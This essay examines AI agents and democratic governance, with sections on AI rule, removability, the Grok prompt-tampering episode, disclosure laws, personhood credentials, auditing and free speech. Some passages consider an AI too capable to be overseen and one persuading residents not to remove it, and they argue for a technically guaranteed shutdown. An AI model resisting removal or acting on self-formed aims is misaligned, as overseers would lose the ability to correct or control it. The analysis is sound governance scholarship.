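In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI. He still rejects AI rule, arguing that a people, as distinct from its individual members, needs the chance to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. A town that argued for a year and then gave up its bypass to save the meadow would have done something together that it could not have done by following an instruction. Families on Mill Street might answer that the town's moral achievement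 doesn't justify making them breathe exhaust fumes. Donahue's objection seems strongest when all the options are tolerable, and weaker when a wrong decision would seriously harm somebody.

### Whether citizens could remove an AI decision-maker

Estlund also argues that a minority under majority rule loses one decision at a time, whereas epistocracy leaves some people "formally and permanently subjected" to others. Landa and Pevnick (2019), who quote this passage, object that the argument works better for direct democracy than for representative democracy, in which a few officials decide for everyone. But voters can replace those officials, so the comparison with AI depends on whether they could replace an AI agent too.

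The political philosopher Philip Pettit explains why public control matters even if the agent governs well. He defines people as free when no one has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A kind master who never gives an order still has that power, and so does a benevolent AI system if citizens have no effective way to challenge it.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, apply this to systems that summarise what the public wants. They think such summaries can help citizens understand themselves but should never bind them. In a vote, everybody can see that each person counts once, and that everybody else sees this too. A language model's summary comes with no such assurance, and the justification the model gives for it may have little to do with how the model produced it. They also worry that if people came to regard a system as superintelligent,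 nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Parliaments delegate power to central banks, for instance, because they can monitor the banks and take the power back. If the ruler were far more capable than its overseers, it would understand them better than they understood it. Courts, audits and elections normally back one another up, but Rost expects them to weaken together in this case because they all depend on people being able to tell when something has gone wrong.

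Rost's argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, and removing an agent may require less understanding than Rost suggests. Residents can notice that lorries still use Mill Street two years after the agent promised they would not, even if they can't follow its reasoning. But they need someone other than the agent to count the lorries, a way to switch it off without its cooperation, and a chance to discuss its record without it arguing its case to each of them in private. Otherwise, an agent that out-argues champion debaters could talk them out of removing it even if it had done badly.

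*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) proposes a more limited use of AI competence. Elected assemblies would consult language models in place of some human experts, who are scarce, expensive and often tied to an industry or a profession. Members would still debate the advice and vote on it, which should filter out some of the errors. Špecián also suggests having models argue against one another and write dissenting opinions. But if every member consulted the same model, debate and voting might not filter out an error they all shared.

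AI might also help the losing side accept a decision that people have made. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their lives and their views on topics such as the minimum wage. Others can then explore a chart of the interviewees' predicted positions and listen to clips of them describing their experiences. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw decisions go against their stated preferences, those who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate and the other participants as more rational. Using the chart didn't consistently make them more willing to talk to one another.

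The participants were paid strangers who didn't have to live with the outcome, so residents who lose a meadow may be harder to reconcile. People can also come to see a process as more legitimate without it becoming any fairer. Still, the design has AI convey people's views to one another and leaves the judgement to them.

### Companies, operators and agents

People already have power over what AI systems say, and debating whether an AI system should rule can distract from this. The company that builds a model decides what it will argue across all its users, and an operator decides what one agent or fleet of agents will argue. If an agent ever acts on an aim it formed itself, it will have some power that neither the company nor the operator gave it.

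An episode in May 2025 illustrates the company's power. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social media platform, X. On 14 May it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that when journalists asked why, Grok attributed the replies to an instruction from its creators. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed the next day that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions to require a specific response on a political topic.

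xAI called the change unauthorised. Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made it, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that it bypassed the company's normal review. If so, one employee could change overnight, without any colleague's agreement, what a widely used chatbot told people about politics. This change was easy to notice because it was clumsy, but an instruction to mention the costs of immigration slightly more often than the benefits might have gone unnoticed for months.

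Companies don't have complete control either. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July 2025, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third. Musk had publicly complained that Grok was too "woke", so he probably didn't want the leftward shift.

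Operators have less reach than the company because they must find their own audience, but they can be much harder to identify. A developer who runs an agent under the name Town Helper can stay anonymous while benefiting from the trust that millions of people place in the underlying model. Self-formed aims are the least established of the three sources of power, because neither Moltbook nor the attack on Scott Shambaugh showed that an agent had formed its own aims. The possibility still matters for design. Rost argues that people's ability to shut down an AI system with governing power must be guaranteed technically, not just by law, and a forum host could apply the same principle to an agent's account.

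Power can also change hands. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar describe a person who knowingly befriends an AI companion, whose provider later sells the business. The new owner can then use her trust in the companion to steer her politics. Lazar and Cuéllar think this would work better than advertising, because people give more weight to the opinions of those whose approval they want. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how effective companions would be at manipulation.

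### What agents could do for democracy, and for which public

Lazar and Cuéllar expect agents to amplify weaknesses that democracies already have, such as economic inequality and the influence of very large companies. One of their less familiar worries is that obedient agents could replace the officials who normally carry out a president's orders. Those officials can object, delay or resign, so replacing them would remove a check on the president.

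Lazar and Cuéllar also see ways in which agents could strengthen democracy. An agent that worked only for its user could filter her news according to her interests instead of a platform's. It could warn her when a companion or an advertiser was trying to manipulate her, or help her contest an official decision if she could not afford a lawyer. Many such agents could help people organise, which usually takes more time than they have. Lazar and Cuéllar think this is feasible because many companies now offer capable models and the cost of running them is falling. But users would need to be able to switch providers, and a few firms tend to dominate digital markets.

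They would not hand collective decisions to agents, even loyal ones. They see democracy as a fair way to settle competing claims as well as a way to find good answers, and they think people who lose need a procedure simple enough to understand and challenge.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object that, in much of the work on AI and democracy, AI developers and many researchers picture the public as individuals who set their interests aside, exchange reasons in a temporary group and arrive at a view that software can summarise. Farrell and Han think politics mostly happens in lasting groups with interests of their own, such as parties, unions and congregations. People accept defeat partly because they expect to bargain with the same opponents again and may win next time.

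The main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural organisers. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, some of its members were furious and others approved. The coalition stayed together because its leaders had spent years meeting regularly and negotiating their differences. In 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation. A tool that found the statement most members could endorse would not have created those relationships.

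For the bypass, this suggests asking what happens after the mediator produces its statement. The parents' association and the shopkeepers will face each other again over parking, and they may bargain better then if they negotiated the bypass themselves. Farrell and Han suggest that something like the Habermas Machine might still help an existing group find common purpose. They also concede that strong groups can damage democracy, as some did in Weimar Germany. Their approach offers less to the nurse on night shifts, who belongs to no group and may have a voice only through a random sample or a delegate agent.

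### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Lawmakers have adopted disclosure more widely than any other remedy. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has given users the right to know that they are interacting with an AI system, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. It also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* notes.

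Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists a separate duty for deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore have its staff approve AI-written articles about the bypass and publish them without a label.

US state laws are narrower. California's law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that posed as a resident in a consultation on a bypass, because a consultation is not an election. Utah's 2024 law and Maine's 2025 law mainly concern businesses and their customers.

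Labeling messages as AI-written seems to do little to make them less persuasive. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though nearly everyone who saw one believed it. Labels may matter more in conversations, since Ballot and colleagues found that an AI posing as a person reduced health-related conspiracy beliefs more than one that people knew was AI.

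Labelling an AI agent's argument can be worthwhile even if the label doesn't make the argument less persuasive. A resident may prefer to spend her evening answering neighbours rather than software, however good the software's reasons are. But she can't learn from the label "AI-generated" that a road builder chose the agent's side, which she would probably find more useful. Covert operators will ignore the rule, and once honest operators label their agents, people may too readily assume that an unlabelled account is human.

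### Proving that a person is behind an account

Hosts could instead ask users to prove that they are people. Under a scheme that Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, an issuer such as a government office would check each person once and give her a digital credential. She could then use cryptography to show a forum that she held a valid credential without revealing which one. She would have the same pseudonym each time she returned to that forum, so she couldn't open multiple accounts there. Her pseudonym would be different on other forums, so they couldn't link her accounts.

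The privacy risk depends on who issues the credentials and how well the cryptography works in practice. The issuer has to know who each person is, or scan their face or iris, and a leak could expose people who had good reason to post anonymously. A teacher who criticises the council that employs her might stay silent rather than trust the system. An issuer could also refuse credentials to people it disliked, and residents without documents or a suitable phone might be excluded without anyone intending it.

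A credential also doesn't show who wrote a post, because its owner can lend it to an agent or rent it to a campaign. Requiring credentials therefore makes fake crowds harder to create but not impossible, since an operator would need a thousand willing people to run a thousand accounts.

Forums that want to admit agents could limit how many each operator runs. On Moltbook, where each human account ran about 88 agents on average, a limit of one would have removed nearly 99 percent of them. Forums would need to identify operators reliably, because otherwise a firm could register its agents through employees or shell companies. A limit of one would also give a residents' association with 400 members no more agents than a single person. Hosts would still have to limit each agent's total output.

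### Auditing what models argue

Labels and credentials would not have revealed the change to Grok, since everyone knew that it was an AI system and which company ran it. Finding this kind of political slant requires testing the model regularly. After the episode, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions so that the public could review each change, IT-Online reports, which made outside checks easier. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes one such check, in which the newspaper took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and ran them under the instructions that xAI had used at different times.

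Published instructions show only part of how a company shapes a model, because it can also change the model's political behaviour through training. Auditors therefore need to test what the model does. They could ask it to argue both for and against a road bypass, then compare the number of claims, their accuracy and how often it refuses. They should also ask about non-political topics such as cooking and football, because Grok brought up South Africa when people had asked about something else. xAI reversed the change responsible within about a day, so an annual audit would probably have missed it.

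Auditors have no neutral standard to measure against. A model's answer that one party's tax plan would raise the deficit may be biased, or it may be right. Governments could use this uncertainty to impose their own views. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and another government could define neutrality differently. Independent auditors who published their questions and the model's answers would let readers judge the results, though companies could train a model to do well on questions they had seen. Auditors could reduce that risk by keeping some questions secret until after each test.

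### Legal personhood and free speech

Some US states have ruled out treating AI systems as legal persons, which can own property, sue and be sued. Idaho did so in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting AI personhood. Such laws make it harder for an operator to claim that the agent alone was responsible, and keep agents from acquiring political rights.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that they could be liable for damage they caused. An agent with its own insurance fund might compensate people it harmed even if its operator had vanished. But the fund would also give operators a reason to let the agent take the blame, and requiring operators to carry insurance would protect victims without that drawback. Denying agents personhood also has limits. Someone can still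 set up a company and run it on an agent's instructions, and a permanent ban might wrong AI systems if they turn out to have interests of their own.

Even if an agent has no rights, a state that silences it could violate the rights of the people who run it or listen to it. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI, a companion app, was protected speech. But an operator who uses an agent to publish her own views has a strong claim to protection. The US Supreme Court has also recognised the interests of audiences. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist political mail from abroad.

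A resident may likewise want to hear an agent's case for the bypass, especially if no neighbour has time to read the council's 300-page study. A ban on AI advocacy would deprive her of arguments she could have assessed. Mandatory identification can also do harm. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre because some of the leaflets she handed out against a school tax were signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected her anonymity.

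Listeners also have reasons to want limits on agents. They can't hear their neighbours if agents fill the forum, and they can't judge how much support the bypass has if one firm runs five hundred of those agents. A rule that an agent must say it is AI restricts speech much less than a ban, and it needn't reveal a private person's name. Requiring the operator's name is easier to defend for a company or a paid campaign than for someone like McIntyre. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld the requirement that advertisers say who paid.

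In the United States, the First Amendment restricts governments, not private forums, so a private forum can exclude agents or limit them to two posts a day. A council that runs its own consultation page has less freedom. Limits that apply to everyone, such as one submission per resident and a maximum length, would be legally safer. The council could still let anyone who operates an agent submit a case under their own name, and count it as one submission.
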